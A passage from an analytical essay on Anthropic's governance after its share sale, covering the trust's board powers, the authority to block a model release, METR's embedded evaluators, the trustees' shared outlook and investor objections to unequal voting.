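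If these two call a vote and all four of the trust's directors oppose the release, it is rejected four to three. If one of those four seats is empty, the vote could tie three to three. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive would then have broken the tie in favour of the plan he or she had proposed.

Outside the special approval rule, the trustees can act only through their directors. They have a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but an ordinary release may not count. If they hear about this release in time, they can urge their directors to stop it and remove any who refuse. If they hear about it afterwards, they can appoint directors who will withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic can fairly easily withdraw a model that runs on its own systems, but that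 would not repair the hospitals' networks.

Founder LLC could replace only the three directors it elects, which would not create a majority against the release. Employees and public shareholders have no vote on the release, and the shareholders would probably learn about the model when customers did. Only the officer and the board are therefore certain to have the power to stop the release, and the board might not know that it needs to.

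A refusal will also hold only if the company can afford the delay. Sharma suggests that boards work out in advance how a 90-day pause would affect a company's cash, customers and pay, so that using a safeguard does not cause a financial crisis. Anthropic seems able to afford such a pause. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a pause on one new model would leave the older ones on sale.

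The longer-term pressure is greater. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but an executive who might miss one of those targets would still take Google into account.

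### METR's resident staff

Anthropic has also given access to outsiders who might notice such a release before it happens. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that also assesses OpenAI's models, had access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

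On paper, these terms are more generous than those OpenAI announced a month later for its four embedded assessors. They address a recurring problem, seen at Wirecard and at OpenAI in 2023, in which supervisors know only what executives choose to tell them. Six people who can look around for themselves have a reasonable chance of hearing when a red team is worried.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank or order it to change its practices, whereas METR can only write a report. Even a regulator's powers don't help if it uses them slowly. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023.

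METR also works at Anthropic by invitation. Removing it after a critical report would attract a lot of attention, which gives METR some protection, though less than a legal right to stay would. Its findings would help most if they went directly to the trustees, who can remove directors but don't work inside the company. OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement, in which its safety committee can see Transluce's full findings.

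### Whether the bodies would ever disagree

There is a good case that Anthropic has divided power. Its chief executive cannot dismiss the trust's directors. The trustees, not the founders, can elect a majority of the board, but they don't run the company or profit from it. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and holds mostly non-voting shares. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

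The structure also partly addresses Roberto Tallarita's doubt that an internal safety team could survive unless the company's basic structure included a check on the chief executive. The trust's share is part of that structure, and the people who control it do not work for the chief executive. But the share protects only board seats, and the red team and the Responsible Scaling Officer still work inside the company, where Tallarita thought safety staff were most vulnerable.

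These bodies may, however, share one outlook. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and trustees have chosen their successors since then. The founders are longtime colleagues, and two of them are brother and sister. Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Relying on character is closer to Plato's answer to the question of who oversees the overseers than to Madison's.

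Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees' main fields are global health, national security, economics and physics. They are distinguished people who would probably recognise a cover-up or an executive enriching himself. Recognising a badly designed test of a model's honesty takes a different skill, and they would depend on advice to do it.

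The shared outlook most likely to cause trouble is Anthropic's founding argument, which people can sincerely believe, that powerful AI is coming anyway and so careful companies should be among those building it. A trustee who believes this has a reason to approve a risky release when a less careful competitor is ahead, which is exactly when the policy calls for the trust's approval. The four-eyes rule for European banks is also weaker when the people deciding share an outlook. A shared outlook would matter much less if the danger were a dishonest chief executive, because trustees who agreed with the executive about AI could still object to the lying.

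Investors have a different objection. Large funds have fought unequal voting rights for years because they want to be able to replace managers who waste money. ABC News notes that shareholders also generally dislike public benefit corporations, which give the board more power. Investors still buy these stocks, though. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

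Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes improve a company. Founders with an outstanding business can demand control and still find buyers, so stronger companies may be more likely to have unequal votes. The figures also measure returns to shareholders, while Anthropic's critics worry about harm to everyone else.

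No one is publicly known to have used the powers in Anthropic's governance structure against its management. The trust has appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, but is not publicly known to have removed one over a disagreement. Nor is the board known to have forbidden a release, or a Responsible Scaling Officer to have refused to approve a Risk Report that the chief executive supported. At OpenAI, by contrast, the head of the safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay.

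The silence could mean that Anthropic's managers proposed nothing the others wanted to stop, that they dropped plans after a quiet objection, or that the checks were too weak, or the people applying them too friendly, to have mattered. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Until the share sale, Anthropic's leaders answered mainly to investors who had deliberately chosen an unusual company. They now have shareholders who can sell within seconds of a disappointing quarterly report.
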